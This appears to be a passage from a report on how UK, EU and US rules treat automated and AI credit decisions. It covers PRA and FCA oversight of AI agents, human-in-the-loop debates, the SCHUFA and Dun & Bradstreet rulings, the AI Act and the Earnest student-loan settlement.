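The PRA calls models dynamic when they "autonomously" adapt or recalibrate in response to new data. It says banks should test such a model after a material change, including one that builds up over time, by comparing the old and new outputs with what actually happened.

Gradual change is easy to miss. Suppose a credit model updates itself every week, and the bank treats an update as material only if it moves the estimates by more than 5%. Each update raises one type of applicant's estimated chance of default by 1% of its previous value. If the estimate starts at 4%, then after 26 weeks it is

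4% × 1.01²⁶ ≈ 5.2%

With a cut-off of 5%, the lender would approve this applicant in January and refuse an identical one in July, although no single update came near the threshold. A reviewer looking at individual files would struggle to notice such a slow change. In its slides for a meeting with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA suggested keeping a running total of small changes and warned that checking a dynamic model every six months may not be enough.

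### A named senior manager

Under Britain's senior managers regime, regulators approve the people who hold a bank's top posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The PRA expects the statement of the most senior manager responsible for model risk to include the model risk framework. That manager's job may include making sure that validation is independent, staff have enough resources and problems are fixed promptly.

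The same manager is accountable whether a website wrongly refuses 500 people or an underwriter clicks "confirm" on 500 wrong refusals. A bank therefore can't shift this responsibility to a junior reviewer by adding an approval step. It also can't shift it to a supplier, because the PRA holds boards and senior management ultimately responsible for models they buy.

The senior manager is responsible for the framework, not for each decision. Owners, developers and users keep their own duties, and users must take a model's known limitations into account. An underwriter who reads a score is clearly a user. When a website applies the score automatically, no one reads it, so the bank needs to name someone as the user, perhaps the head of online lending, or in practice no one will have the job of considering the limitations.

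Regulators can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that person's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reasonable steps are harder to define when an AI agent takes thousands of actions a day. The law firm Freshfields (2026) sees a review of AI by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, as preparation for people delegating tasks to AI instead of merely getting help from it. Freshfields expects this shift to make accountability and human oversight considerably more complex.

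In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, its response to the same review, the industry body TheCityUK said its members wanted clarity on how the senior managers regime applies to specific uses of AI, particularly those involving unregulated technology suppliers. Some wanted the FCA to give examples, while others wanted any clarification to deal with clearly defined problems.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

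The FCA has long maintained that it will not write rules specifically for AI, so it published examples on 19 October 2026 to help firms apply the existing rules. It updated the page on 1 December. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision, contact with firms and AI testing programmes. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), identifies three areas of focus: customer treatment, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running.

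In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, says the examples show that accountability and controls matter particularly where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. AI that only gives advice still informs decisions, so on his reading a firm can't escape scrutiny just because an employee makes the final decision.

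BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argued that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects, and saw a gap in senior managers' accountability for AI. Five weeks after the examples appeared, the FCA published a separate page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so it at least addresses the kind of supplier that worried TheCityUK's members.

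### How much autonomy British firms allow

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. The percentages below are shares of those 105 firms. They add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent.

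| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

Press reports led with the 2%, or about two firms. Nearly half the firms have agents that act within predefined rules, and these may also act without anyone approving the particular case. Many of those actions are probably minor, since the most common agents write code or help with office work. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

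The table also leaves out most older forms of automation, such as a website that refuses applicants below a cut-off score. The survey's 2% therefore doesn't measure how many financial decisions in Britain take effect without human approval.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer to measuring that. It covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and counted uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack reported that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The two 2% figures don't show whether anything changed in two years, because the 2024 figure is a share of all AI uses and the later one is a share of firms that have a certain kind of agent. If one firm in fifty had a single fully autonomous use among a hundred AI uses,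 the share of firms would be 2% and the share of uses would be far smaller.

The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, though the regulators warn that changes in the sample and the questions limit the comparison.

Controls have not kept up. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide policy on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Firms also depend heavily on suppliers, which provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Assurances alone would not be enough for models covered by SS1/23, because the PRA expects a bank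 to validate its own use of a supplier's model and check the results against its own outcomes.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

In October 2025 the PRA held two meetings with chief risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). The PRA's slides covered controls for AI models, including clear triggers for new validation, fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, kill switches. They did not mention having a person approve each decision.

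One of the PRA's warnings still affects reviewers. Banks often use software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's result, and an underwriter may read the output as a list of reasons. The PRA cautioned that these methods are likely to mislead when inputs are correlated, as financial data usually are. For example, income and rent tend to rise together, so the software might attribute a refusal to high rent when the main cause was low income. The underwriter would then check the tenancy agreement, find nothing wrong, and never look at the payslip that contained the error.

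In February 2026 the Bank of England published a summary of three other meetings, held in late 2025 with large international banks, banks focused on Britain, and insurers. Several participants praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Several also thought that traditional validation could not continue in its present form as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. The summary records that agentic AI had also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems.

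An agent that handles a complaint may read a letter, search the customer's account, choose a policy and draft a reply, all within seconds. Having a person approve every step will slow the agent to the speed of an ordinary employee, but a reviewer who sees only the reply may not know that the agent searched the wrong account.

The AI Consortium, a group of bankers, technologists and academics that advises the Bank and the FCA, discussed the same problem that month. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought that keeping a human in the loop could become increasingly difficult as firms move agents from back offices to markets. They also discussed whether "human in the loop" should have one meaning across the industry. One member feared that errors would become so varied and hard to detect that firms might need to monitor a system's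 components in real time, as well as its outputs. Such monitoring would go further than the bankers' proposal to focus on outcomes, and would cost more.

By May, officials were expressing doubts too. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. The two bodies are not entirely independent of each other, since the Bank's governor chairs the board.

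The industry comments need some caution because the bankers spoke anonymously and their firms would save money if regulators cared less about human review. The Consortium's views are not official policy either. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and a person looking at one case can't see some risks. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen if agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the committee's warning that this could amplify market volatility. If ten firms' agents all propose selling the same bond, each firm's trader may see a sensible trade and approve it.

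### What would replace approval

Suppose a bank's agent decides 2,000 disputed card payments a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 40. If staff review every decision before it takes effect and catch half of the errors, they prevent 20 a day. (As before, they may also overturn some correct decisions.)

The bank could instead let the decisions take effect and have staff independently decide a random 100 of them, without seeing the agent's answers. It investigates if they disagree with the agent's decision in six or more cases. If the staff are always right, the chance of an alarm is

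P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5

where r is the agent's error rate and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. At the usual 2%, the bank gets a false alarm on about 1.5% of days. If a faulty update pushes the error rate to 10%, it gets an alarm on the first day with a probability of about 94%.

So with a twentieth of the work, staff would almost certainly discover a serious fault within two days. But they would help far fewer individual customers, because on a normal day the sample contains only about two of the 40 errors, and the other 38 customers have to complain or accept the result.

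The bank could add limits, for example by allowing the agent to refund no more than £500 per case and £100,000 per day. The daily limit caps the bank's losses from wrong refunds, but does not protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. To protect them, the bank might also halt the agent if its refusal rate, normally 40%, rises above 50%. This would still not catch the faulty update, because the rate would rise only to 48% even if all 160 extra errors were wrongful refusals.

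Members of the AI Consortium pointed out that using a kill switch to halt a faulty agent could also stop payments across the financial system. A fallback helps, such as an older model or a team that can handle urgent cases, but the bank has to keep it ready before anything goes wrong.

### The reply from defenders of approval

The main argument for approval is that it can stop an error before it reaches anyone. Sampling and monitoring let some errors through, and the bank learns from them. That may be acceptable for a £40 refund, which the bank can correct the following week. It is much less acceptable when a wrongful mortgage refusal makes a house purchase fall through, or when the bank can't reverse a large trade.

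In the FCA's *AI consumer research*, customers also clearly preferred human oversight and accountability, and were less willing to use AI as its autonomy increased. These findings are about trust and don't show that reviewers find many errors. But a bank needs its customers' trust, and UK data protection law gives people subject to significant automated decisions a way to obtain human intervention.

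Large trading firms have also been slow to give up human approval of trades. 凤凰网 reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself. These firms can afford extensive monitoring and have a strong incentive to trade quickly, so their caution deserves some weight.

Overall accountability does not replace approval. A senior manager who fears the regulator has a reason to pay for good controls, but cannot inspect 2,000 disputes a day. If the bank drops its reviewers, somebody still has to do the testing and monitoring, and about half of the firms in the 2026 survey did not report ongoing monitoring.

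The critics are right that requiring people to approve every decision is a poor use of their time when the cases are small, numerous and reversible. Approval is worth keeping for large or irreversible decisions, provided the reviewer has time to read the file and has information beyond the model's explanation. The 22% of firms whose agents need approval only for certain actions already divide the work roughly this way. How well this works depends largely on who writes the list of those actions and whether anyone checks it when the agent is given new work.

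## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as the decision

Bank regulators look at how a firm controls its models, whereas European data protection law gives rights to the person a decision affects. Some of those rights apply only when no human made the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as a decision made without a human, even if the agency lends no money and someone at a bank signs the refusal.

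### A refused loan and a trade secret

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed were wrong.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, in effect describing an advised decision with its score as the advice.

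OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the main legal question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

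The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, even though the word "right" suggests that an applicant has to claim it. There are three exceptions: a firm may make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

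A European lender can therefore refuse loans automatically if one of the exceptions applies and it has the safeguards in place. Breaking the rules can lead to a large fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes an October 2026 case from outside lending. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had not told drivers enough about the process. Uber has appealed.

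### How a score became a decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. In OQ's case, the Court treated SCHUFA's calculation of the credit score as the decision, rather than the bank's later refusal. If the refusal had been the decision, a bank employee's involvement could have taken it outside Article 22.

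The Court first noted that the GDPR does not define "decision", and held that the term is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The second condition was then easily met, because SCHUFA's computers produced the score without human involvement. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

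The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. On this reasoning, the bank employee becomes involved too late to affect whether the decision was automated, because the score already exists. The employee's role does matter to the third condition, because an employee who often departs from the score weakens its effect.

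The Court's main reason was that applicants would otherwise have less protection when two companies split the work than when one did it all. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe it, but generally could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

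Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. The Court did not ban credit scoring. It left the German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The German court doubted that it did, because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

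The gap argument is weaker when a bank builds its own score, because the bank then holds all the information and can't shift responsibility to an outside supplier. The older question of whether the bank's employee contributes enough to make the decision a human one probably matters more then.

### Three lenders with the same score

Suppose an agency sells one score to three lenders. Each lender receives 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of the applicants have low scores.

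| Lender | What happens to low scorers | Number refused | Is the score a decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The website refuses them all | 1,000 | Yes |
| B | An underwriter reads each file and usually refuses | 850 | Unclear |
| C | An underwriter weighs the score with payslips, savings and bank statements | 550 | Probably not |

With Lender A, both the agency's score and the website's refusal are automated decisions, so both firms need an exception. The agency would still need one if the lender replaced the website with a clerk who confirmed every refusal.

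Lender B is a harder case because the Court gave no percentage. A refusal rate of 85% may fall short of "almost all cases", and 150 people got loans despite their low scores, so someone was evidently reading the files. But "almost all cases" comes from the German court's findings of fact. The test in the ruling is whether the lender draws strongly on the score, which could be true at a lower refusal rate. Verfassungsblog (2023) also points out that the finding that the score was a decision depends on how banks behaved. If the banks had behaved differently, the same score might not have been a decision.

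The refusal rate doesn't show whether underwriters draw strongly on the score either, because they may refuse the same applicants for other reasons. People with low scores often have low incomes and little in savings, which an underwriter can see from the file. Lender B could test this by having underwriters decide 200 low-scoring files without seeing the score. They refuse 85% of such applicants when they can see it. If they still refuse 80% without it, the score makes little difference. If they refuse only 40%, the score accounts for more than half of the refusals. "Draws strongly" would more naturally describe the second result, but the ruling doesn't require lenders to run such a test.

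Lender C is probably outside the rule. The Court looked at what happened to people with insufficient scores, and Lender C refuses only 55% of them. Its overall figures could be misleading. If it approves all 9,000 applicants with better scores, its decisions match the score in 9,550 cases out of 10,000, or 95.5%.

Lender C's position would be less clear if it automated the process with its own model, which combined the agency's score with income and savings. The final refusal would then be the lender's automated decision. But if the agency's score counted for only a third of the result, the lender might not be drawing strongly on it, and the agency might not have to explain that third to the applicant. That would reopen part of the gap the Court wanted to close.

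The same score can therefore be a legal decision about lender A's applicants but only advice about lender C's. The agency may not know which it is, because it doesn't see how lenders use its scores. It could ask them to report the share of low scorers they approve, which is 0% for lender A, 15% for B and 45% for C. American regulators defined this "low-side override rate" in 1997 but have since dropped it from their guidance. In Europe, a bank that stops counting overrides also loses some of the evidence about whether it or the agency is making its lending decisions.

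### The €10 phone contract

In OQ's case, the Court of Justice of the EU said that people have a right to information about automated decisions but did not say how much is enough. It addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain why she was refused the contract.

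An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced their result, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The explanation must make clear which of the person's data the firm used and how. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

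With a traditional credit score, this is simple to do. Suppose the model estimates a 6% chance of default and the lender refuses everyone above 5%. In the logistic formula, 6% corresponds to z = −2.75. If one recorded missed payment added 0.4 to z, then without it

z = −2.75 − 0.4 = −3.15  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^3.15) ≈ 4.1%

The lender could tell the applicant that it refused the loan because of a missed payment in March and would otherwise have approved it. An applicant who had not missed that payment would know at once what to dispute. The formula alone would help much less, even if the applicant could follow it.

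This kind of explanation is harder to give for a model in which many factors interact, since removing the missed payment might matter only for people with short credit histories. The Court said that complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The ruling also overrode an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret.

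An explanation matters because the safeguards in Article 22 depend on people using them, and more people are likely to ask for a human to look again if they can see what went wrong. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports. (American law also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer decided.)

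### The AI Act: oversight even when AI only advises

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead classifies AI systems as high-risk largely by their purpose. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does. A credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk even if its score only advises an underwriter.

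Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names as a particular concern where a system gives recommendations. The Act differs most from data protection law in recognising that the person overseeing a system may trust it too much. Under the GDPR, a person's involvement can take a decision out of Article 22.

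Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every case. A lender could still refuse loans automatically while staff monitor the results and can halt the system. Reviewers who know about automation bias may still fail to resist it.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and must handle its design, testing, documentation and instructions. A deployer uses the system, and must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that deploys a credit-scoring system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it is using the system. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider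 and deployer.

The division is less clear when an agency like SCHUFA runs the system itself and sends the bank only a number. The agency is plainly the provider, and probably a deployer as well. The bank could argue that it uses a score, not an AI system, and so has no duty to give its underwriters the training and authority that the Act requires. As in OQ's case, the human reviewer and the model would be at different companies.

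Refused applicants may also get a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a person made the decision. However, the applicant must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU revised the Act first. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the revision delays some compliance requirements. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt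 until their design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to avoid redesigning old models.

Some credit scores may never be covered by the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system suggest that certain uses of logistic regression fall outside the definition, and many traditional credit scores are logistic regressions. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so applicants have the same rights whether the score that automatically decides their case is simple or advanced.

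### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. One amendment would let firms use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

The dispute is over the word "necessary". On a strict reading, automation is never necessary for a loan contract because a bank employee can decide the application by hand, so lenders could hardly use the exception. On a looser reading, automation is necessary if the bank could not otherwise offer its product, such as a loan approved within a minute. Businesses wanted the text to include the looser reading because without it they can't be sure their online lending is lawful.

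Critics thought the package did more than clarify a word. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the package would move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warned that automation could become the default in credit and that human intervention could become a formality.

Member states also had doubts. An early Council compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft stated that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating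 position on 21 October 2026.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. According to Duball, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped that it would do so in the first quarter of 2027. A parliamentary adviser at the same conference expected the talks to take longer. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

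### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful.

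The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. Rijo explains that a firm there may now make significant automated decisions if they don't involve sensitive data and the firm offers safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender like A therefore needs no exception to refuse ordinary loan applications automatically.

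Lender B faces much the same uncertainty in Britain as in the EU, but for a different reason. The British test concerns what the underwriter contributes, while the ruling in OQ's case concerns how much the score influences the result. An underwriter might spend twenty minutes on each file, have full authority to depart from the score, and still refuse 97% of low scorers. That could well count as meaningful involvement in Britain, but in the EU the score might already be a decision. British courts may take the 2023 ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain had left the EU.

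The British approach has some merit. If admitting that a decision is automated adds little burden for a lender, it has less reason to pay someone to pretend to review the decision. But more errors will take effect before anyone looks at them, and correcting them will depend on the applicant asking.

### Token review and other objections

The most common objection to both tests is that a firm can satisfy them with a person who does nothing useful. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful human involvement, not a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a clerk who confirms every refusal would not meet the requirement.

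That answer works for the clerk but is less convincing for a conscientious underwriter who has authority and competence and still trusts the score too much. The ruling in OQ's case is useful here because it is based on what happened to the applicants. Good intentions are no defence if an underwriter refuses nearly everyone with a low score because of that score. Experiments can test whether underwriters depart from scores and whether doing so improves the results.

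Looking at results can penalise a good score. The more accurate a score is, the more closely a sensible lender will follow it, and the more likely it is to count as a decision. To avoid this, a lender could tell its underwriters to approve more low scorers, whether or not the files justified it, and some of those borrowers would default.

Under Article 22, a lender that openly relies on a reliable credit score can try to use the contract exception, explain its refusals and provide a competent person to review complaints. This would probably help a wrongly refused applicant more than having an underwriter glance at every file. The exception is harder for credit agencies to use because they usually have no contract with the people they score. It refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could include the bank, but the Court did not say whether an agency may rely on the bank's contract.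 If it can't, the agency would need the applicant's explicit consent or a national law that authorises its scoring.

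## The Earnest settlement: automatic rules and human discretion at a student lender

In Europe, a refused applicant's rights can depend on whether a person took part in the decision. American lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons whether or not a person was involved. A 2025 settlement in Massachusetts with the student lender Earnest concerned alleged failures in its automatic rules, its scoring model and its human underwriting.

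### What the parties settled

Earnest Operations mainly makes and refinances private student loans. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the company would pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that takes the place of a lawsuit.

Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. No court weighed the evidence, so what follows about Earnest's lending is the attorney general's account. The agreement doesn't include the number of applicants harmed or the size of their losses. It releases Earnest and its employees from the attorney general's civil claims over this conduct, but applicants who were refused loans can still sue.

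### From application to refusal

An application generally went through three stages, which Earnest called prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. The first two included "knockout rules", which refused anyone who missed a fixed requirement. Until June 2023, one rule refused every non-citizen without a green card, the American permit for permanent residents. It applied before the applicant had submitted a full application, and Earnest did not assess the person's ability to repay. A doctor on a work visa with a high salary would have been refused immediately, without an underwriter seeing the file. The attorney general alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

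Earnest's models also produced a score, which was used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The first refinancing model was a scorecard. People chose its factors and weights, which they hypothesised would predict default. Until September 2017, one factor was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

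Suppose two applicants have the same salary, savings and payment record, but one attended a college with a default rate of 3% and the other attended a college with a rate of 12%. The second applicant gets a lower score because of other people's defaults. A lender could defend this by showing that the college's rate helps to predict repayment among otherwise similar applicants. According to the attorney general, Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether its chosen factors were predictive and never tested its models for unequal effects.

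Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone at a top law firm even if the score pointed to a higher rate. One adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold, and some people with similar finances got different results.

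Staff apparently knew there was a problem. In internal messages, they discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments. But Earnest had no set way of recording exceptions, so it would have struggled to calculate the override rates that American regulators once expected of national banks.

### How a model inherits underwriters' mistakes

The attorney general made two allegations about training. The first is that Earnest trained its refinancing model on "arbitrary, discretionary human selections" of variables. The second is that it designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The second allegation is more serious for anyone who hopes that automation will remove human bias.

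The agreement does not describe how Earnest built the later model. A common way to replicate past decisions is to label each old application "approved" or "refused" and fit a formula that predicts the label. The formula estimates what the underwriters would have done rather than whether the borrower will repay.

Suppose underwriters considered 1,000 applicants from well-known colleges and 1,000 from other colleges, and the two groups were identical in everything that affects repayment. The underwriters approved 800 of the first group and 600 of the second. A logistic regression trained on those decisions would give attendance at a well-known college a weight of

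b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

The model would estimate an 80% chance of approval for the first group and 60% for the second. If the lender then automatically approved everyone with an estimate above 70%, everyone in the first group would get a loan and nobody in the second would. The cut-off would widen the gap created by the underwriters' preference from 20 percentage points to 100. A real model has many more factors, so the groups would overlap and the gap would usually be smaller, but a cut-off can still turn a moderate human tendency into a rule with no exceptions.

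Random mistakes in the human decisions used to train a model matter less than mistakes that many underwriters share. If one underwriter is stricter on Friday afternoons and the model has no information about the day or the underwriter, those refusals mostly average out over thousands of files. The model can therefore be more consistent than the people it copies. But it still learns shared errors, such as a common preference for certain careers and degrees. The attorney general's account includes both random and shared errors.

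Such errors are also hard to find afterwards. A validator who compares the new model with the old decisions will find close agreement, because the developers were trying to reproduce those decisions. Comparing the model with actual repayments is a better test, but the lender only has repayment data for applicants the underwriters approved. A lender can partly fix this by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing how many repay, though it has to accept some extra defaults.

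This complicates the advice in SR 11-7, the former American guidance, under which frequent or successful overrides were a reason to rebuild the model. A lender should build its underwriters' judgment into the next version only after checking that the judgment was right. Earnest would have found it difficult to check this without good records of the exceptions.

### Accurate reasons, whoever decided

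The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under it, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. A statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough.

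The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, matches the reasons to the way the lender reached the decision:

| How the lender refused | Reasons it must draw on |
|---|---|
| On the score alone | Factors that the system actually scored |
| On a person's judgment alone | Factors that the person actually reviewed |
| The applicant passed the score, then a person refused | Factors that the person reviewed |
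| The score fell in a middle band, then a person refused | Factors from both the score and the review |
| By an automatic rule | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by adding a person. In the middle-band case it has more to explain, because it must draw on the person's reasons as well as the factors the model used. The duty is lighter than the European one in another respect, since the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

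For a credit score, the CFPB accepts several ways of finding the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's default rate | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Savings | 10 | 16 | 6 |
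| Income | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Payment history | 22 | 21 | None |
| Total | 55 | 71 | |

The college's default rate is the main reason for this refusal, followed by savings. At Earnest, employees who refused an applicant by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational factors, even though the models used them. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another one.

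If this applicant's letter mentioned only savings, the applicant might save for a year, earn the full 16 points, reach a total of 61 and be refused again. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* warns that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on a form when the true one isn't listed.

Earnest later used another model to generate the reasons for refusing applicants, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the first model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how it had done so. Although a human was involved, the employee was guessing, and a wrong guess would leave the applicant unable to dispute the real reason.

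In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the content of any of the documents. The regulation requiring reasons still applies, so a lender with an opaque model has gained very little from the withdrawal.

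### Unequal effects without intent

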